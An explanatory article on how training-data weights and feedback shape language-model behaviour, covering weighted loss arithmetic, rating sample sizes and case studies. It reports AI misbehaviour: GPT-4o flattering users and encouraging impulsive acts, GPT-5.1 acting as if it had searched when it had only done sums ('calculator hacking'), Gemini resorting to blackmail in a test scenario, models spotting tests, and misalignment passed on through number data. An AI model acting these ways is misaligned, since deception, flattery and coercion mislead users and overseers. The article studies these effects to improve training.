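# Steering a language model's behaviour by reweighting its training data through feedback

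## How data weights act on a model

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. That text includes web pages, books, computer code, conversations and examples of declined requests, and developers decide how much of each to use. Their choice affects both the model's knowledge and its behaviour, such as how warm it sounds, how often it declines requests, and whether it answers a plain question with a block of code.

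Reweighting through feedback means changing how much each source contributes to training, based on what a trained model does. A *source* is one dataset, or one group of similar data, with a single *weight*. The weight, or share, is the fraction of training that the source supplies, so all the weights sum to one. The sources and their weights together form the *mixture*. *Feedback* is any score that people or automatic tests give to the model's outputs and that developers use to change the mixture. Developers repeatedly train a model on a mixture, collect scores for its outputs, and adjust the weights.

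Algorithms can set the weights, but Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmix* that practitioners often tune them by hand. While building the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, they also kept adding, removing, revising and splitting datasets, so the list of sources changed along with the weights. Developers shape a model's personality in a similar way. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, describes character training, the part of training that shapes a model's manner and values, as largely a matter of controlling the language in the training data. For example, developers remove stock phrases such as "Certainly", and researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. According to Lambert, there was very little public research on character training by mid-2026. Most published experiments on data weights measure prediction error or test scores,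 so they provide only indirect evidence about character.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage has its own data and therefore its own mixture.

Pretraining starts from random parameters and trains the model only to predict the next token, using a very large body of text. The result is a saved copy of the parameters, called a base checkpoint. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), this stage uses the most resources and only a few organisations carry it out, while others start from the checkpoints it produces.

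Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with example responses and learns to imitate the responses. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one of the two marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. (A reward model is a model trained to score responses in place of a human judge.)

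A source is a body of text in pretraining, a set of worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, a set of pairs in preference tuning, and a set of tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the text it learns from. In each case, the weight sets the source's share of the stage. The arithmetic is simplest for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which use the same measure of error.

### The weighted loss

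That measure is the loss. On a single token it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs a loss of about 2.3. Let θ stand for all the parameters, and let Lᵢ(θ) be the average loss on source i. With k sources and weights w₁ to wₖ, training tries to make this sum small:

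L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₖLₖ(θ)

It does so in many small steps. The gradient of a loss, written g, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, so moving the parameters a little against the gradient lowers the loss. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, and one step therefore looks like this, with η a small number that sets the size of the step:

new θ = θ − η(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ)

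Training on each data source moves the model's parameters in a particular direction. The source's weight affects the model only by scaling that movement.

Developers can apply a weight to a data source by sampling the source more often, or by leaving the sampling alone and multiplying the source's loss. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *FastMix* that the two methods have the same objective. Under weighted sampling, the program draws from source i with probability wᵢ, so the expected gradient is w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ, where gᵢ is the expected gradient for source i. Under loss weighting, the program draws from each of the k sources with equal probability 1/k and multiplies the loss by k·wᵢ. The k cancels, which gives the same expected gradient. With four sources, a weight of 0.4 means either drawing from the source 40 per cent of the time, or drawing from it 25 per cent of the time and multiplying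 its loss by 1.6.

Filtering out an example gives it a weight of zero. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) formally define selection as assigning each example a weight of 0 or 1, and a mixture as assigning one common weight to all the examples from a source. They note that filtering takes less compute than loss weighting, because a filtered-out example never passes through the model, whereas loss weighting has to process every example at least as far as its loss.

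Filtering out a source sets its weight to zero. Under a fixed training budget, the other sources fill its share, so removing a source that held 20 per cent and keeping the rest in proportion raises every other source's share by a quarter. Less extreme changes in weight can also be useful. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, *Olmo 3* (2025) found that repeating the better documents more often, in graded steps, gave more capable models than a flat cut-off that kept some documents and discarded the rest.

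### Where practice departs from the formula

Weighted sampling and loss multiplication give the same expected gradient, but training estimates that gradient from small batches, and the two methods' estimates differ in how noisy they are. Suppose a source makes up 1 per cent of the data, the developer wants it to count for 20 per cent, and each batch holds 100 examples. Weighted sampling puts about twenty of the source's examples in each batch. If the developer instead samples in natural proportions and multiplies the loss, a batch holds one such example on average, counted twenty times, and more than a third of batches hold none.

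Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, measured the difference between loss weighting and weighted sampling by training a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of gradient size between batches was 2.25 with loss weighting and 0.62 with weighted sampling. Sampling reduced the loss on Romanian faster, but it was more likely to cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training sentences at the expense of new ones. In a parallel experiment with French, heavy sampling overfitted Romanian before French had finished improving. With enough training, the two methods reached the same loss on held-out text.

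Overfitting of this kind points to a larger gap in the formula, which treats a source as inexhaustible. Real datasets are finite, so a high weight on a small one means repeating it. The number of passes over a dataset equals the training budget times the source's share, divided by the size of the dataset. WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, holds about 117 million tokens. At a share of 20 per cent, a run of 585 million tokens reads it once, and a run sixteen times longer reads it sixteen times, so most of the WikiText in the longer run is text the model has already seen, even though the weight is the same. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model learns as much from up to about four passes as it would from new text, with diminishing returns after that. In the paper's own experiments, which mixed WikiText with web pages,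 the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText fell as the budget grew. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, the best share at about one-sixteenth of the budget differed from the best share at the full budget by 0.85, where possible shares range from 0 to 1.

If the training budget is fixed, raising one source's share means cutting text from others. If a developer instead adds data and trains for longer, the shares shift without any source losing text. For example, suppose chat supplies 40 million tokens of a 100-million-token run, and a developer adds 20 million more tokens of chat. Chat's share rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the other sources' combined share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, although the model reads exactly as much of them as before. The statement "the chat share went up by ten points" could describe either approach, but the resulting models will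 differ.

Response length also affects how much weight a source has. Developers often count a mixture in examples, but the usual fine-tuning loss, as *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes it, averages over tokens and weights each one equally. If one source supplies 10 per cent of the examples with responses of 1,000 tokens, and another supplies 90 per cent with responses of 100 tokens, the first source has about 53 per cent of the tokens and therefore of the weight in the loss. Averaging within each response first, and then across responses, restores its weight to 10 per cent. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), whose training examples differed in length by a factor of up to a hundred, reports that token averaging lets long texts dominate the gradient, while averaging by example encourages brevity. As a compromise, it scales each example by the inverse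 square root of its length, which would give the first source above about 26 per cent of the weight. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) averaged by token in a first stage of fine-tuning and by conversation in a second, a switch that changes the effective weights even if the mixture stays the same.

Token averaging also means that sampling and loss weighting are not exactly equivalent. The program divides by the number of response tokens in the batch, which varies, so an example counts for less when the other responses in its batch are long. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) includes a derivation showing that this random divisor changes the expected objective as well as adding noise. The discrepancy is probably small for most purposes, but a developer who reports a weight should at least state what it is a fraction of.

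### Retraining and further training

Once feedback has led to new weights, the developer must decide where the next round of training starts. The developer can return to the checkpoint from before the stage and rerun the whole stage on the new mixture, so that the old mixture has no effect on the model. Alternatively, the developer can train the current model further, which takes less compute because the added run can be short. The new weights then apply only to the added steps, which start from parameters that still contain everything the model learned under the old weights.

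Suppose a model trained for 10,000 steps with 20 per cent safety data, and feedback suggests that 10 per cent would have been better. Retraining from scratch can use 10 per cent throughout. Continuing for 2,000 steps with no safety data lowers the share over the whole of training only to 16.7 per cent, and reaching 10 per cent would take 10,000 extra steps in total. Setting a source's weight to zero prevents further training on it but does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

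Traces of old training data can last a long time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a statistical test for signs of the order in which a model was trained on its text. In Pythia, a family of open models, signs of the earlier text were still unmistakable after 70,000 further training steps. That test concerns memorised text, however, and behaviour can be less durable. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy took Qwen3-32B models that others had fine-tuned to reduce self-interested misbehaviour in test scenarios about murder and about the model copying itself out, and trained them further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, one model had lost 88 per cent of the improvement. Another, which had been trained on documents about the intended values before its fine-tuning,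 had lost 39 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Further training partly erases what a model learned earlier, so the order of the data affects the result. de la Fuente and Conmy saw this with general-purpose examples that the model had answered itself. Mixing these examples in from the start preserved both the trained behaviour and the model's score on a hard science exam. Adding them afterwards restored the exam score but weakened the behaviour.

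*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a tighter test of order alone. Late in pretraining, two copies of a one-billion-parameter model were trained on the same web text and safety text, with the same data weights but in opposite orders. Both then went through identical fine-tuning and preference tuning. The preference data rewarded helpfulness, and both models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. On three tests, refusal fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 percentage points in the model trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the model trained on it first.

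Lu and colleagues also found that the same data can affect two models differently even when the models score alike, which is a problem for anyone who steers by making small corrections to the current model. Two versions that differed only in their last stretch of pretraining scored within about one point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following after fine-tuning. The same preference tuning then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in one and 24.0 in the other.

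### Why one source moves several behaviours

All data sources adjust the same parameters, which produce every behaviour. A training step that makes the model better at imitating chat examples also slightly changes how it responds to a medical question or a request for a script. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The reward depended only on arithmetic, but refusal of harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the version whose pretraining had ended with web text. An unintended change like this is called a *side effect*.

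If a behaviour can be scored, the gradient of its score, b, lists how fast the score rises as each parameter rises. One training step moves the parameters by −η(w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ), where η is the learning rate, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on source i, and wᵢ is that source's weight. To a first approximation, the step changes the score by −η(w₁ b·g₁ + … + wₖ b·gₖ). The dot product b·gᵢ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. Tan and colleagues derive the same expression for loss on held-out data. Each source has one such dot product for each behaviour, and its weight multiplies all of them. Changing the weight on chat data therefore scales the warmth it teaches and its effect on refusals by the same factor.

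Adding up each source's effect on each behaviour over a whole training run gives a table with a row for each behaviour and a column for each source. Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured such a table for task accuracy in *A helps B while B hurts A*. They generated eight kinds of exercise from one set of neuroscience papers, fine-tuned models on many combinations totalling 6,000 examples each, and estimated the effect of each kind on the others. For Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions by 5.3 points, while replacing it with critiques of research methods lowered accuracy by 9.7 points.

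Each source's effect is measured relative to an average source because the shares sum to one. Raising one source's share means lowering another's, so experiments at a fixed budget reveal only differences between sources. Siboni and Rostami prove a version of this for their design, and *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) also states every source's effect relative to the average.

Because the weights must add up to a fixed total, a developer with k sources can make only k−1 independent adjustments. With three sources, the developer can set at most two behaviours at will, and the third follows from them. Two chat datasets with nearly the same effects give little more control than one, because moving share between them changes almost nothing. Letting the budget vary adds one more adjustment, the length of training, which scales all the sources together.

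### A worked example

In a hypothetical example of how the tie arises, a developer fine-tunes an assistant on chat, code and safety data. The table shows how many points each score changes when a source's share of the data rises by one percentage point. A wrongful refusal means refusing a harmless request.

| Behaviour | Chat | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Wrongful refusals | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
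| Unneeded code | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

Users complain about wrongful refusals, and the developer wants to cut them by 2 points without changing anything else. Only the code source affects unneeded code, so keeping that score constant requires keeping the code share constant. Any share taken from safety must therefore go to chat. Moving one point of share from safety to chat changes wrongful refusals by −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, so a cut of 2 requires moving 5 points. The same move changes warmth by 5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = +3, which makes the assistant noticeably warmer even though the developer wanted warmth unchanged. No other choice of weights cuts wrongful refusals by 2 while keeping the unneeded-code score constant.

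Measuring the effects from a different baseline does not help either. If every entry in the warmth row were higher by 1, the sum would be 5 × 1.4 − 5 × 0.8, which is still 3.

The developer can let a different behaviour worsen instead. For any reweighting of these three sources, the change in warmth equals −1.5 times the change in wrongful refusals minus 0.7 times the change in unneeded code. To keep warmth constant while wrongful refusals fall by 2, the developer has to accept a rise of about 4.3 in unneeded code. This takes roughly 8.6 points more code data, 7.1 fewer of safety and 1.4 fewer of chat. Better feedback or a better algorithm would not change this trade-off, because it comes from the data.

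To break the tie, the developer needs a new source or edited data. Suppose the developer collects examples that answer harmless but alarming-sounding questions in a neutral tone, and each point of share given to them lowers wrongful refusals by 0.5 without affecting the other two scores. If this source gets 3 points of share, 2 from safety and 1 from chat, wrongful refusals fall by exactly 2, while warmth and unneeded code stay the same. Editing the data changes the entries in the table. If the developer rewrote the safety examples so that they no longer taught refusal of harmless requests, the +0.3 would shrink, and wrongful refusals would fall even if the shares stayed the same.

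### How far the approximation reaches

The approximation behind this arithmetic holds only for small changes. The entries are slopes measured at one mixture and from one starting checkpoint. When the parameters move, the gradients change, and so do the slopes. Shares also cannot fall below zero, so the 5-point move is impossible if safety data makes up only 4 per cent of the mixture.

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that a linear model of how data shares affect loss fits well within one short round of training, and that an exponential model fits well over a whole run. In the exponential model, each added point of share removes a constant fraction of the loss that remains above some floor, so each point lowers loss by less than the one before. The value of one source can also depend on the presence of another, so *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) adds a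 term for every pair of sources, which is zero if either is absent. Siboni and Rostami found that one number per source explained about 77 per cent of the variation in accuracy on untried mixtures for Qwen3-32B, and that adding terms for pairs raised this to 84 per cent. On a second body of text with far fewer test items, the pair terms made predictions slightly worse.

A linear approximation sometimes holds over a wider range of data weights than theory guarantees. Baniecki and colleagues trained about a thousand small models on mixtures of 288 sources, with nearly every source either absent or at its maximum, and a linear fit ranked the results as well as more flexible curves did. They had capped each source so that no text would repeat at full size, which removed one of the main causes of diminishing returns. They also measured only prediction error on standard benchmarks. Warmth or refusal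 may not respond as linearly, because a disposition (a tendency that shows across many situations) might hardly change over a range of data shares and then shift suddenly.

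## What the feedback measures and how its errors spread

In the worked example above, the developer knew exactly how each source affected each behaviour. In practice, developers have to estimate those effects from feedback, so errors in the feedback end up in the weights. Some errors are noise from a small sample, and collecting more scores reduces them. Others come from scoring the wrong thing, and collecting more scores then makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer without correcting it.

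### What each kind of feedback captures

User ratings come from people using the model for their own purposes. Before release, OpenAI gives a candidate version of ChatGPT to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses shown side by side, and their patterns of use (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Nobody has to imagine the conversations in advance, so ratings can reveal problems that no test covers. But users judge a response as they read it. They notice at once if it is rude or useless, but they notice much less often if it is subtly wrong or if following it will hurt them a month later.

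Expert readers can look for those things. At OpenAI, staff who know the company's guidelines for model behaviour talk to each candidate model and can report that something seems off before anyone has defined the problem. But they read far fewer conversations than users produce, so they will miss most rare failures, and their impressions are hard to weigh against numerical results.

A language model can judge thousands of responses against written criteria, and its verdicts can come close to people's. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three language models and five people check four trained models' answers to 300 prompts for safety. The language-model judges marked 2.0 per cent of the safest model's answers and 33.7 per cent of the least safe model's answers as unsafe, while the people marked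 3.3 and 38.0 per cent. Both groups ranked the four models in the same order.

A judge model can assess only what it is shown. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll hid models' written reasoning from a judge that estimated how often those models misbehave. The average error grew slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using a different judge barely changed their ranking of 15 models, but that judge also came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal a preference shared by both judges.

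False alarms are a particular problem for rare behaviours. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which ran automatic raters on responses to 50,000 user prompts, notes that many of the positives are probably false. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 responses, it will flag at most 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. These false alarms cancel out when the developer compares two data mixtures, provided the false-alarm rate is the same for both. The rates will differ if one mixture makes the model's prose more dramatic and the judge mistakes that for deception.

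A reward model learns from human preferences and then scores any response almost instantly, which makes it practical to use during training. It learns whatever distinguished the preferred responses in its training pairs, including accidental features such as length or a particular word. It is least reliable on responses unlike those in the pairs, and training a language model to raise its scores tends to produce such responses.

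Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so developers can easily repeat them and compare data mixtures on the same material. They cover only what their designers thought to include, and models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a detector model to classify transcripts of GPT-5.2 as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the benchmark will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

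Loss on a reference set measures how much probability the model gives to text the developer wants it to resemble. Every token contributes, so the measure has little noise and can separate mixtures that ratings could not. But the model generates no text during the measurement, and the average loss may barely change even when the model's behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a 200-token reference answer opens with a word that commits the model to helping, and a new mixture lowers the probability of that word from 0.9 to 0.5. In its own responses, the model may now begin differently half the time, perhaps with a refusal. The loss on that token rises by 0.59, but the average over the answer rises by only 0.003.

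### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose users rate each response as good or bad, and about half are rated good. With n independent ratings, the measured share of good ratings, p, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 400 ratings that is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The difference between two mixtures, each with 400 ratings, has a standard error of about 3.5 points because it combines the errors of both rates. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 6.9 points.

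If one mixture is truly 2 points better, a comparison with 400 ratings each will detect the improvement only about 8 per cent of the time. Whenever it does, the measured gain will be at least 6.9 points, more than three times the true one. The number of ratings per mixture that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, this comes to 9,800 ratings per mixture. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000.

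Developers can use a smaller sample if they score both models' responses to the same prompts, because a hard prompt then lowers both scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the required sample size halves to 4,900. Collecting repeated ratings from the same people increases the number of ratings needed. If two ratings by one user have a correlation of 0.2, then 400 ratings from 40 users, ten each, carry about as much information as 143 independent ones.

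Trying many mixtures adds a further error. If ten equally good mixtures get 400 ratings each, luck will make the top scorer appear about 3.8 points better than it is, on average. Its score will probably drop when the developer collects fresh ratings. Collecting more ratings of one trained model also doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the developer retrained on the same mixture.

### Whether evaluations find rare failures

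A developer may not see a single case of a rare behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction p of responses, the chance that n independent responses contain none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, that chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. Finding no cases in 1,000 responses therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, or about 3/n in general. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still produce 3,000 cases daily.

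Larger samples lower the bound, as long as they resemble real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a method called deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. A judge model counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Once the newer model was in use, they ran the same judge on its real traffic and compared the rates.

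Outside researchers have no access to that traffic, so the OpenAI team also tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations per model to predict how often behaviours would occur. Their predictions differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.003 per cent. Even on these old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed a new habit at roughly its real rate. In this habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search.

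Public conversations can reveal fairly rare failures in ordinary chat, but they work much less well for tasks in which the model uses tools or works through many steps. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such tasks were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Private data did not always help either. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service, and suspect that the main one was the software used to generate the responses. Very rare failures will usually be missed, because a sample of a million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of including something that happens once in ten million.

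Small changes are also hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but developers who adjust weights are often looking for smaller changes than that.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of the company's checks. The release finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

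OpenAI trains ChatGPT models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

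Adding a useful signal can reverse which response training favours, depending on the signal's weight. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering response 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the candid response wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same scores make the flattering response win by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training reinforces flattery.

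The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

User feedback was also part of the reason OpenAI missed the problem. The automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and the test results, and approved the update. It had therefore used users' reactions both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, and the second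 use could not correct a bias already in the first.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and allowing problems with personality, reliability or deception to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would change its use of feedback so that it emphasises users' long-term satisfaction.

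### The goblin habit

A flaw in a reward can also produce a quirk small enough to survive several releases. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

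The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern.

OpenAI compared pairs of outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, one with a creature word and one without. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the creature version higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Even so, as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Side effects like this are to be expected when all behaviours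 depend on the same parameters.

The habit could also spread through data. OpenAI reused some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a later model could learn the words by imitation and then produce more of them for the next dataset. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so this case cannot show how much of the effect came from the reused text and how much from the reward.

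OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to suppress the habit when the model is used in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

### From reward signals to data weights

Both cases concern reward signals in reinforcement learning, and neither tested a change in data weights, but part of the reasoning still applies. If a developer uses user ratings to choose a mixture, by hand or through an automatic search, sources that make the model more agreeable will tend to gain weight, because users tend to rate agreeable answers higher. In the goblin case, reusing outputs also changed the mixture, since it added a new kind of text to the fine-tuning data.

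Feedback errors can have more precise effects in reinforcement learning, which scores individual responses and can reinforce a single word, than in reweighting, which can only raise or lower the weight of whole sources. If a judge scores mentions of goblins too highly, reweighting could favour a source that is full of them, but it could not create the habit if no source contained anything like it. The damage from a flawed score should therefore depend heavily on what the sources contain.

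### Traits inherited from a teacher model

It is hard to establish what a source contains when another model wrote it. In distillation, a teacher model writes responses and a student model learns to imitate them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reason to examine this stage closely, because the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored much like the released models on a range of safety tests after supervised fine-tuning alone. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

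In June 2026, Google DeepMind followed up with an experiment on three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: it expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and prepared several sets of responses. One set was the original responses from that data, which two models other than Olmo had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

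Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, and largely disappeared when the other teachers did. The prompts were identical, so the difference must have come from the responses. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

The team also mixed Gemini's responses with Olmo's in varying proportions, which is close to varying a data weight. Date confusion increased smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail rate was noisier and seemed to rise with fewer Gemini responses. In one run, Gemini wrote the responses to only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all cases where one of the models had refused, and blackmail still increased. A source with a weight below 1 per cent can therefore affect a serious behaviour that has no obvious connection to it.

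Some small groups of prompts mattered much more than others. For date confusion, it was the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where a response involved role-play. Using Gemini's responses for just one of these groups was enough to produce the corresponding trait, and replacing only those responses with Olmo's was enough to remove it. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, which suggests that removing the data responsible for a behaviour may not fix it.

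DeepMind's explanation is that the remaining Gemini responses still favour the trait. Deleting the clearest examples gives the student nothing else to follow, whereas replacing them demonstrates a different behaviour in the same situation. The experiments do not show whether the remaining responses contain mild versions of the trait that the filter missed or lead the student to adopt a general character that includes it.

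### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model, a second copy of GPT-4.1, on those numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made a student give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

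In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the filtering might have missed meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to the right trait any better than chance.

There is a mathematical reason to expect traits to transfer between copies of one model. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a small change d to the teacher's parameters gave it its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some prompt with respect to its parameters. On that prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step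 with d is η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any prompt, even one about numbers, therefore tends to move the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. The argument depends on the shared starting point and does not guarantee that any particular trait transfers.

Cloud and colleagues accordingly found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using families of small models that differ in only one or two respects. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

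| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results are above chance, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but the effect is usually small without one. DeepMind's team argued against subliminal learning as the cause of its own results because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. That argument is reasonable, since transfer between different models tends to be weak, but it is not conclusive.

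Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a number called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent.

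Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak to the choice of learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained. Full training could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full training, in a model with 160 million parameters. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, although LoRA makes it much stronger.

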